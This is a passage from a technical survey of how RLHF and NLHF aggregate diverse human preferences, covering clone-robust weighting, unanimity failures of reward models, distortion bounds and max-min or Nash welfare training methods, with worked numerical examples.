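Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a remedy in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together, and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. A near copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original.

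In one illustration, three responses sit at three corners of a square and have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a fourth response close to the third raises the total weight near that corner from 37.5% to only 42%. If all responses counted equally, it would rise from a third to a half.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a copy of a response changes the scores of existing responses by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough. The standard method, which penalizes large scores, lacks this guarantee. Their weighted model ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, so red wins the five-rater example if green has more than a fifth of the weight. Whether it does now depends on how the developer represents responses rather than on paraphrases, because the representation determines how much of the space is closest to green. The proof also assumes that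 raters feel similarly about responses that are close together, which would fail if the representation placed a sentence next to its negation.

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but each topic's average score stayed about the same under the weighted method. The test shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because it used one prompt and simulated raters. Procaccia and colleagues also caution that ordinary answers to such a prompt may not fall into such distinct categories.

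Maximal lotteries satisfy cloning-consistency, so they need no weights to handle exact copies, meaning alternatives that every rater ranks side by side. But such copies are rare when many people vote. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found none in 1,070 sets of rankings from Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates.

When copies are only nearly exact, the guarantee fails. Take 101 raters:

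| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a | b | c |
| 50 | c | b | a |
| 1 | a | c | b |

If only b and c are available, c wins by 51 to 50 and gets all the probability. When a is added, it beats both b and c by 51 to 50, so c's probability falls from 100% to zero. All but one of the raters rank a next to b. If the last rater had also ranked a next to b, below c, then c would have kept all the probability.

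Delemazure uses this example to prove that every rule that follows the majority on two options is sensitive to near copies, however close the copies are. The weighted reward model is such a rule. Adding a near copy changes its scores only slightly, but if the vote is close, that can put a different response on top, and a policy without a penalty will switch to it.

Maximal lotteries are safer from near copies when majorities are clear. To overturn a Condorcet winner, a near copy of a losing response must win over enough raters who rejected the original to bring the winner's share down to 50%. That takes at least 10% of raters in a 60–40 vote, but only 1% in a 51–49 vote. Under Borda scoring, even exact copies can change the winner when the majority is clear.

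### When the reward model overrules everyone

If all raters prefer x to y, then x has the higher Borda score, because anyone who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it. A reward model that can give each response any score therefore respects unanimous preferences. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they cannot change one score without changing others.

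Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, can reverse a unanimous preference. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and many others, even when every rater's votes are complete.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains and simplifies an example with two features and two groups of raters. The larger group likes responses with a high sum of the two features. The smaller group likes responses with a low first feature and ignores the second. The groups rank three responses, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in opposite orders. The best linear fit to these votes gives the second feature no weight, so the score depends only on the first feature and rises with it.

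We now add a near copy of each of the three responses, and the copy of (0, 0) has features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to (0, 0), the larger group because its sum is higher and the smaller because its first feature is lower. Each disputed comparison now appears four times in nearly the same form, so the comparisons keep their relative weight and the fit hardly changes. The reward model still gives the copy a lower score than (0, 0), because the large differences that the groups dispute determine almost the whole fit and the small improvement that both want has little influence.

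Larger models do not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, even with only three raters, unanimity can fail for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. But their examples need more responses as the model grows, so the theorem does not rule out a larger model that handles a given set of responses correctly.

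Richer features can also make a single score harder to fit. Dong and colleagues point out that when a model can distinguish more responses, there are more majority cycles to fit, which no set of scores can reproduce. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the differences between the compared responses in its training data point equally in all directions of feature space and all have the same length. Even then, the model may go against majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should always follow majorities, since its result would then flip whenever a group's share crossed 50%.

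These theorems prove that reversals can happen, but they do not show how often they happen in deployed reward models. They also do not cover the preference models used in NLHF, which are networks of limited size too and could misjudge a pair on which all raters agree.

### Which response each method chooses

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, both methods usually select a single response, but not always the same one. The next table compares them on populations from earlier examples. It assumes that votes are accurate, that the reward model can give each response any score, and that the comparison pool contains every response in equal proportion.

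| Population | NLHF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Blue | Red |
| The same raters without green | Blue | Blue |
| 51 rank L, C, R; 49 rank R, C, L | L | L |
| 40% put b first; 60% put b last and split over a₁, a₂ and a₃ | a₁, a₂ and a₃, a third each | a₁, a₂ and a₃ tie for the highest score |
| 45% rank red, blue, green; 35% blue, green, red; 20% green, red, blue | Red 60%, blue 10%, green 30% | Blue |

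In the last row, RLHF always chooses blue, the colour that NLHF chooses least often. Blue loses to red, but its large win over green gives it the highest Borda score. The 35% who put blue first do much better under RLHF, and the 20% who put green first lose the share that NLHF gives them.

Changing the pool can change RLHF's choice in the first and last rows, but it cannot help the 40% bloc in the fourth. The average Borda score over the pool is always 1/2, because every win for one response is a loss for another. A response that loses every head-to-head vote, as b does, scores below 1/2, so it can never come first.

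## Average welfare and strongly felt minority preferences

In the five-rater example, the maximal lottery always gives blue, while a reward model gives red if green is common enough in the comparison pool. The rankings are not enough to determine which result leaves the raters better off on average, because they do not record how much each rater likes each colour. If most raters mildly prefer one response and the rest strongly prefer another, following the majority can lower average satisfaction. Training can account for this only if the votes include some information about how strongly raters feel.

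### One set of rankings, two best answers

Suppose each colour has a utility between 0 and 1 for each rater. Both sets of utilities in the next table fit the five rankings.

| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set 1: each of the three** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Set 1: each of the two** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Set 1: average** | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| **Set 2: each of the three** | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
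| **Set 2: each of the two** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Set 2: average** | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In set 1, the majority would be nearly as happy with red as with blue, so red has the highest average. In set 2, the majority likes only blue and the minority doesn't like any option much, so blue has the highest average. If every rater votes according to their ranking, the votes are the same in both sets.

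One way to measure the loss in welfare is to divide the best achievable average utility by the average a method achieves. Always answering blue gives a ratio of 1.47 in set 1 and 1 in set 2, while always answering red gives 1 in set 1 and 3.33 in set 2. A method's distortion is the highest ratio it can produce over all the utilities that raters might have. If these two sets were the only possibilities, always answering blue would have lower distortion than always answering red. Answering blue 69% of the time and red 31% would have even lower distortion, because its ratio is 1.28 in both sets.

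But many other utilities fit the same rankings. If the three give blue 0.01 and red 0.005, and the two give red 1, then red's average is 67 times blue's. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) explain in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that without assumptions about utilities, no rule that always picks a single response has bounded distortion. With many voters, the best rule that uses chance picks a response uniformly at random, ignoring the votes.

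### Votes that reveal strength of feeling

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get much better guarantees by assuming that raters are inconsistent, and more so when little is at stake. A rater whose utilities are u(x) and u(y) prefers x to y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with its logistic curve σ, applied to each rater separately instead of to the whole population. The comparison sharpness, β, measures how reliably a rater picks the response with the higher utility. At β = 5, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but picks a response with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 in only 62%.

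A majority with a weak preference now votes for it less consistently. In set 1 at β = 5, the three raters who rank blue first choose it over red only 73% of the time, while the other two almost always choose red. Red therefore beats blue by 56 to 44, and NLHF without a penalty always gives red. In set 2, blue beats red by 67 to 33 and NLHF always gives blue. In both sets, NLHF gives the colour with the highest average welfare. In set 1 it no longer does so once β exceeds about 8, because the majority then chooses blue often enough for blue to win.

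The same applies to the 51 raters who find response a slightly better phrased and the 49 who find it insulting. If the 51 have 0.1 at stake, the 49 have 1, and β is 5, response b wins 68 to 32.

To see how large a minority with strong feelings must be to win, suppose b is worth 1 to each member of the minority and nothing to the majority, while a is worth less than 1 to each member of the majority and nothing to the minority.

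| Value of a to each majority member | Minority share at which b has the better average | Share at which b wins the vote, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 17.7% | 31.9% | 49.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 34.6% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When β is 1, the vote nearly always favours the response with the better average. When β is 20, a minority that cares ten times as much as the majority needs 43% of the raters to win. Majority rule lowers average utility whenever the minority is large enough for its preferred response to have the better average but too small to win the vote. At β = 5, for example, a minority of 15% that cares ten times as much gets nothing, although its preferred response, b, would give an average utility of 0.15 and the majority's, a, gives 0.085.

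The shortfall arises because the curve σ, which gives a rater's chance of choosing x, flattens out as the difference in utility grows. At β = 5, a utility difference of 1 moves that chance only about four times as far from 50% as a difference of 0.1. If σ were a straight line, the margin in each vote would be proportional to the difference in average utility, and any response that won all its votes would have the highest average. Halpern and colleagues note that any curve other than a straight line causes this problem, even when there are only two responses.

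### The worst case for NLHF

Gölz and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee by enclosing the curve between straight lines. Two slopes matter:

- L = 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, where it is steepest;
- ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the average slope of σ between 0 and β, which is about 0.099 when β = 5.

Let d be u(x) − u(y) for one rater. If d is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most βLd. If d is negative, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at −β and 0, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most βℓd. Since utilities are never negative and ℓ is no larger than L, both cases give

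σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over raters replaces each utility with its average. Writing U(x) for the average utility of x,

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)).

Swapping x and y gives a matching lower bound. A vote share therefore restricts the possible average utilities, even though it doesn't determine them.

The guarantee for NLHF now takes three steps.

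1. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π* the policy with the best average utility. The equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π*, so P(π ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≥ 0.
2. By the bound above, L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π*) ≥ 0.
3. Rearranging gives U(π*)/U(π) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

At β = 5 the limit is about 2.53, so NLHF achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing a realistic β based on how often a rater picks their least favourite response over their favourite. If this happens 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

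With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the first step needs a small change. At the penalised equilibrium,

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π′.

If π′ is no further from the reference model than π is, the two penalty terms add up to zero or less, so π still scores at least 1/2 against π′. The rest of the proof is unchanged. NLHF therefore has the same guarantee at every τ, but only compared with policies that are no further from the reference model than its own. Even a policy that serves people badly passes this test perfectly if it is identical to the reference model.

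The bound is loose when raters mostly agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a tighter bound, which also covers NLHF without a penalty. The loss in average utility is at most (L/ℓ − 1) times the disagreement. Disagreement is the average utility if every rater got their own favourite, minus the average under the best single policy. In set 1 it is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. At β = 5 the policy's average is therefore at least 0.70, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.35.

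### A minority that cares ten times as much

No method that sees one comparison per rater can improve on the general bound in every case. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which the votes contain no useful information at all. At β = 5 it can look like this:

| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of every other response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
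| **Average** | 0.199 | 0.080 |

The minority votes for response a almost every time, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, a gets exactly half the votes against any other response. The other responses also tie with each other, since each rater values them equally. All the pairwise votes are therefore tied, even though a has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response.

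Suppose there are 100 responses and any of them could be the special one. The data look the same in all 100 cases, so no method can do better than guessing. In at least one case, the method gives the special response at most 1% of the time, so its average utility is at most 0.081. Gölz and colleagues increase the number of responses, reduce the majority's utility towards zero, and shrink the minority to keep every vote tied. The ratio then approaches 2.53, the same limit as for NLHF.

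With several comparisons per rater, a method could in principle identify response a by noticing that some people always choose it. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any method, including NLHF and RLHF, that assigns at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every vote.

Small changes in the size of the minority have large effects. If it shrinks to 19%, response a loses every vote by about 49.5 to 50.5, and NLHF without a penalty never gives it, even though its average utility is still more than twice that of any other response. At 21%, a wins every vote and NLHF always gives it, which leaves the other 79% with nothing. Taking strength of feeling into account changes which group wins, but the winning group still gets everything.

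The proof that NLHF is optimal relies on having many responses. With only two, mixing them can give a better guarantee. Suppose β is 5 and the votes split evenly. Always giving the same response allows a ratio of up to 2.53, because the other may have passionate supporters. Giving each half of the time limits the ratio to 1.43. If *a* beats *b* 51–49, always giving *a* allows a ratio of 2.25, while giving *a* 64% of the time and *b* 36% limits it to 1.56.

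Mixing helps less as the number of responses grows, because each response gets a smaller share of the probability. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, but on a divisive question many of them may express one of two positions. If raters care only about the position, the two-response case is more relevant, and someone concerned about worst-case average welfare has a reason to mix when the vote is close.

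### The worst case for RLHF

The guarantee for reward models is weaker, and its proof uses the linear bounds twice. Without a penalty, RLHF gives the response x with the highest Borda score. Let x* be the response with the best average utility and V the average utility of the comparison pool. Since x scores at least as high as x*, applying the upper bound to x and the lower bound to x* gives

ℓ · U(x*) − L · V ≤ L · U(x) − ℓ · V.

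The highest Borda score is at least 1/2, so the upper bound also gives V ≤ (L/ℓ) · U(x). Substituting this into the first inequality gives U(x*)/U(x) ≤ (L/ℓ)², the square of the limit for NLHF.

Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF can really be that bad, but they show that its distortion is always higher than NLHF's if the comparison pool is unfavourable. For large β, it is at least about β and at most about β²/4, while NLHF's is about β/2. Their formulas give these values:

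| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The next population is a rounded version of the one that produced the lower figures. It shows how the comparison pool can cause errors in a reward model at β = 5.

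| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

Response a beats b with 50.2% of the vote and c with 57.9%, so NLHF always gives a, which also has the highest average welfare. If b makes up 98% of the comparison pool and the other two 1% each, a response's Borda score is almost entirely its share of the vote against b. Response c gets 50.5% against b, slightly more than a does, so RLHF always gives c and achieves less than a third of a's average welfare. Here majority rule benefits the 34% who value response a highly, while RLHF denies them that benefit in exchange for a tiny gain to most of the others.

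A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a tiny group has unusual tastes. At β = 10 the group is about one rater in 2,200:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One rater in 2,200** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Everyone else** | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Almost everyone would like c, but the reference model hardly ever gives it, and training can't make it common because the trained model must stay close to the reference model. That leaves a and b, which the reference model gives equally often. The comparison pool consists almost entirely of c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often they beat c. Response b wins 0.050% of these comparisons, mostly because of its few supporters, and a wins 0.035%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and the model trained with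 RLHF gives b almost all the time.

That leaves all but one rater in 2,200 with nothing, and the average utility is about 220 times lower than if the policy gave a. The ratio grows roughly in proportion to e^β/β. In a direct vote, a beats b by 73 to 27, and NLHF under the same limit would almost always give a. RLHF favours the tiny group here because the reward model has very little data on the one comparison that matters, not because the group's strong feelings justify it.

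The distortion of RLHF can even be unbounded at a fixed β if developers do not draw the two responses in each comparison independently, for instance if they usually pair one response with the same alternative. NLHF's guarantee still holds as long as raters see every pair often enough.

These extreme results depend on comparison data that look very different from the reference model's output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for a version of RLHF that caps extreme reward scores, distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's share of the comparison pool and its share of the reference model's output. If the two shares never differ by more than a factor of 10, B is about 2.3. In the example with one rater in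 2,200, B is very large because c dominates the pool but the reference model almost never produces it.

Oko and colleagues show that when the pool matches the reference model, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as NLHF's does. Brodkey and colleagues note that this matches NLHF's guarantee only up to a constant factor. Developers are close to this case if they collect comparisons on the reference model's own responses, but may not be if they reuse comparisons of another model's responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually cause RLHF to fail. The welfare argument for replacing RLHF with NLHF is therefore strongest when the comparison data do not come from the reference model.

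### What a good average leaves out

The results of Gölz and colleagues are a serious reply to the charge that majority rule ignores how much people care. With many responses and one comparison per rater, no other method guarantees higher average welfare in the worst case. But the reply depends on raters choosing less consistently when their preferences are weak. As β grows, raters follow even their slightest preferences, and the guarantee weakens without limit. If raters reliably pick the better-phrased of two answers, their votes look the same as those of raters who care deeply about the choice.

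The model also assumes β is the same for everyone. Only the product of β and the difference in utility affects a vote, so a hurried rater with a lot at stake votes in the same way as a careful rater with little at stake. If the other 79% cared just as much as the 21% minority that won every vote, but rated carelessly, with a β of 0.5 instead of 5, the votes would be the same. NLHF would still always give a, but the majority's response would have almost four times the average utility. A group can therefore gain influence by rating more carefully than others, whether or not it cares more.

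Maximizing average utility guarantees nothing to any particular group. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a and 40% prefer b, and that each rater gets a utility of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other. Always answering a gives the best possible average, 0.6, so the ratio is 1, but the 40% get nothing. A developer who knew everyone's exact utilities and wanted the best average would do the same. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as necessary but not sufficient when people's preferences differ. Protecting the 40% requires a different objective, such as raising the lowest group's utility, and some of these objectives require more than one comparison from each rater.

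Brodkey and colleagues used real ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people to measure the effect on groups. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and trained on those comparisons alone. The starting policy served each coffee equally often, and training could move only a limited distance from it. They then compared each group's average utility with the highest average that any single policy within that distance could have given the group. The six overlapping groups included the whole population and groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

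For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.12 under the starting policy. NLHF raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. In these simulations people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. Since the whole population was one of the six groups, its average ratio was at most 1.28, which suggests that NLHF can do much better on real preferences than in the worst case. At β = 4, the worst-served group's average ratio was almost the same, at 1.27.

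The researchers chose the groups partly because some of them had unusual tastes, so the results do not show how often NLHF makes groups worse off. Giving every option equally often does not protect groups in general either. In a second study, a language model playing different personas rated six answers, two of them wrong, to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-served group had a ratio of 1.36 under NLHF and 1.74 under the policy that gave all six answers equally often.

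## Objectives that protect the worst-off group

A developer who wants some guarantee for every group has to build it into the objective. Max-min welfare and Nash welfare are the two standard ways to do this. Both depend on how much each group likes each response.

### Max-min and Nash welfare

Divide the raters into groups, and let U_g(π) be the average utility that policy π gives the members of group g. Max-min welfare looks for the policy with the highest value of

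min over g of U_g(π),

so only the worst-off group counts. Nash welfare instead maximises

Σ s_g · log U_g(π), summed over all groups g,

where s_g is the group's share of the raters. The logarithm makes a given gain count for more when a group has little. The name comes from John Nash's work on bargaining and has no connection with the Nash equilibrium in NLHF. Halpern and colleagues give a simple example, in which one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare prefers the first response.

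In utility set 2 of the five-rater example, blue is worth 1 to each of the three majority raters and 0 to each of the two minority raters. Red is worth 0.1 to each majority rater and 0.3 to each minority rater. Everyone likes green less than red, so green gets no probability under any of these objectives. If blue has probability p and red has the rest, each majority rater's expected utility is 0.1 + 0.9p and each minority rater's is 0.3(1 − p).

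- Average welfare is 0.18 + 0.42p, which is highest when the policy always answers blue.
- Nash welfare is 0.6 · log(0.1 + 0.9p) + 0.4 · log(0.3(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 5/9.
- Max-min welfare is highest where the two groups are equally well off. Solving 0.1 + 0.9p = 0.3(1 − p) gives p = 1/6.

The next table adds utility set 1, in which the majority likes red nearly as much as blue. It assumes that raters vote according to their rankings.

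| Objective | Blue's share, set 1 | Blue's share, set 2 | Majority's utility, set 2 | Minority's utility, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0% | 5/9 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Max-min welfare | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In set 2, max-min welfare raises the minority from 0 to 0.25 but lowers the majority from 1 to 0.25. The worst-off group can also be the majority, as in set 1. Always answering red there would give the majority 0.8 and the minority 1, so max-min protects the majority by taking some probability from the minority's favourite.

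These objectives belong to one family, which replaces log U with U^α/α and which Ding and colleagues use to decide whose votes to buy. Setting α = 1 gives average welfare, the limit at α = 0 is Nash welfare, and very negative values approach max-min. In set 2, blue's share is 86% at α = 0.5, 35% at α = −1 and 22% at α = −5. A developer can therefore choose how much priority to give the worse-off group by adjusting α.

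### Training on the lowest-scoring group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned max-min welfare into a training method. The method does not need group labels, but it needs a record of which votes came from the same rater.

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's votes.
3. Refit each reward model to the votes of the raters assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
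4. Calculate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
5. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Then return to step 4.

Once one group's reward has risen enough, another group has the lowest reward and training turns to that one.

The average in step 4 covers all prompts, so a gain on one prompt can make up for a group's loss on another. NLHF never compensates groups across prompts. Suppose a 60% group and a 40% group disagree on two equally common prompts. The larger group gains utility 1 from getting its preferred response on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, and the smaller group gains the reverse. Majority rule gives the larger group its preferred response on both prompts, so the larger group averages 0.6 and the smaller group 0. Max-min gives each group its preferred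 response on the prompt it cares about more, so both average 0.5. For a persistent minority, compensation across prompts may matter more than how the policy mixes responses on any single prompt.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility result. A single reward model fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by the number of votes from each. With two groups, let ε be the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0 if they are identical, and let s be one group's share of the votes. If rewards are weighted sums of features and no feature vector is longer than D, the distance between the single model's weights and the weights that fit this group is at least

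ε(1 − s)/(4D).

The distance grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive. A second theorem uses this distance to derive the minimum reward the group loses compared with a policy trained for that group alone. This is a good reason to expect RLHF to serve small groups badly. But if two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can match both, including the one MaxMin-RLHF trains.

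The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated raters, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case, because neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes. As the ratio between two groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's votes fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original by each group's standards. Each cell gives the win rates for the two groups, with the smaller group second.

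| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| RLHF, groups 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| RLHF, groups 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF identified its groups from an evenly divided set of raters, so the 1:1 row is the closest comparison. In that row, the second group gains between two and eight percentage points. The test used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points. These 2024 results are evidence that an unbalanced pool of raters harms the smaller group, but weak evidence that max-min training beats RLHF on a balanced pool.

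### Later methods

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. Each group has a weight that rises when the model predicts the group's votes badly, and groups with larger weights have more influence on the next update. The prompt includes the group's name, so the model can answer each group differently. The groups then compete mainly for the model's limited capacity, which is a milder conflict than if they had to share one answer.

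Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. But in the training data, each country's most popular answer was the preferred one, so people outvoted within their own country had no influence.

Keeping their votes would cause a different problem, because the method measures prediction error, not welfare. If a group splits 51–49, its average loss cannot fall below about 0.69, while a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. Training would keep adding weight to the divided group even if nothing could serve it better.

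MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small groups because it fits each reward model to one group's votes. The bound on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so the bound for a model fitted to a group's 500 votes is about 4.5 times the bound for one fitted to all 10,000. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it about as well as the majority.

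Their remedy is to describe every group's preferences as a mixture of the same few traits. The method learns the traits from everyone's votes and uses each group's own votes only to learn its mixture. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. If a minority shares no traits with any other group, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF and the minority gains nothing.

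*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the reward it actually gets. In set 2, ignoring the penalty, the majority's regret is 0.9(1 − p) and the minority's is 0.3p, where p is the probability of blue. The two are equal when p is 75%, compared with the 17% that max-min gives blue. The minority can never get a reward above 0.3, but that limit does not add to its regret.

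The method estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type and trains one policy per type. It then trains a single policy, giving more weight to the types with the most regret. On survey data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Mexico had the largest regret under both methods, although it supplied 30% of the raters and Britain supplied 15%.

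### What one comparison per rater leaves out

All these methods require information about how preferences vary between people. Suppose half the votes favour a and half favour b. The raters may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer a and the other half strongly prefer b. Under max-min, any mixture of the two responses is optimal in the first case, but only an even mixture is optimal in the second.

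Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison per rater cannot separate such cases. In their model, a rater's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the weights describe the rater's tastes. Let d be the difference in utility between two responses for half the population, and give the other half exactly opposite tastes. The share of votes for the first response is

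½ · σ(d) + ½ · σ(−d) = ½,

whatever d is. An indifferent population also splits evenly on every pair, so more raters would not help.

A second vote from the same person helps. If d = 5, two independent votes on the pair agree 98.7% of the time in the divided population but only half the time in the indifferent one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a more general result for utilities that are weighted sums of features. One comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the best average utility, but not to learn how widely tastes vary. Two comparisons per rater, or one in which the rater also grades the strength of the preference, are enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. Without the assumption about features, anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify even the average, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows.

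Asking each rater to choose the best of three responses can also identify the distribution of tastes. Suppose L, C and R are political answers at −1, 0 and 1 on a scale, and half the raters have a taste weight of 5 and half of −5. Both groups choose C only 0.7% of the time, while indifferent raters choose it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per rater can be enough. The responses must vary enough in every feature, and which responses a rater sees must not depend on the rater's tastes.

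They also tested this with simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. When each rater made only one choice, offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite pair from 52% and 55% to 58% for both. Models trained on a large dataset with the true types labelled reached 76% and 77%. So even when the data identify the types in principle, recovering them in practice can still be difficult.

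Response times are another possible source of information about how strongly a rater feels, and Halpern and colleagues cite recent work that uses them. But a slow answer may also just mean a long text or a tired rater. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that forced choices can hide non-binary views, which can then look like lasting differences between people.

The easiest improvement is probably to record which votes came from the same person. Many raters already compare more than one pair, and a pseudonymous identifier is enough to link their votes, but NLHF does not use that link.

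### Small groups with little at stake

The most serious objection to max-min welfare is that a tiny group can determine the result. Suppose 99 raters get 1 from response a and nothing from response b, while one rater, whom the developer treats as a separate group, gets nothing from a and 0.1 from b. Max-min gives b 91% of the time. Compared with always giving a, this raises the last rater's utility from 0 to 0.09 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0.09. The last rater has this much influence because b is worth so little to them. If b were worth 1 to them, max-min would give it only 50% of the time.

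Nash welfare avoids this if it weights groups by size. It then gives b 1% of the time, whatever b is worth to the last rater. Minimising the largest regret gives b 9% of the time, but this rises to 50% if the last rater has as much at stake as everyone else, so a single rater can still determine half the answers. If the group wants harmful responses, a developer has to exclude those responses before applying either rule.

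Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that max-min may be too conservative and suggest trading it off against average performance. But a simple weighted sum of the two may not produce much of a compromise. In set 2 without a penalty, blue keeps all the probability until the weight on the lowest group's utility reaches 7/12, and then its share drops straight to 1/6. Nash welfare and related objectives change the shares gradually.

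### Comparing utilities between people

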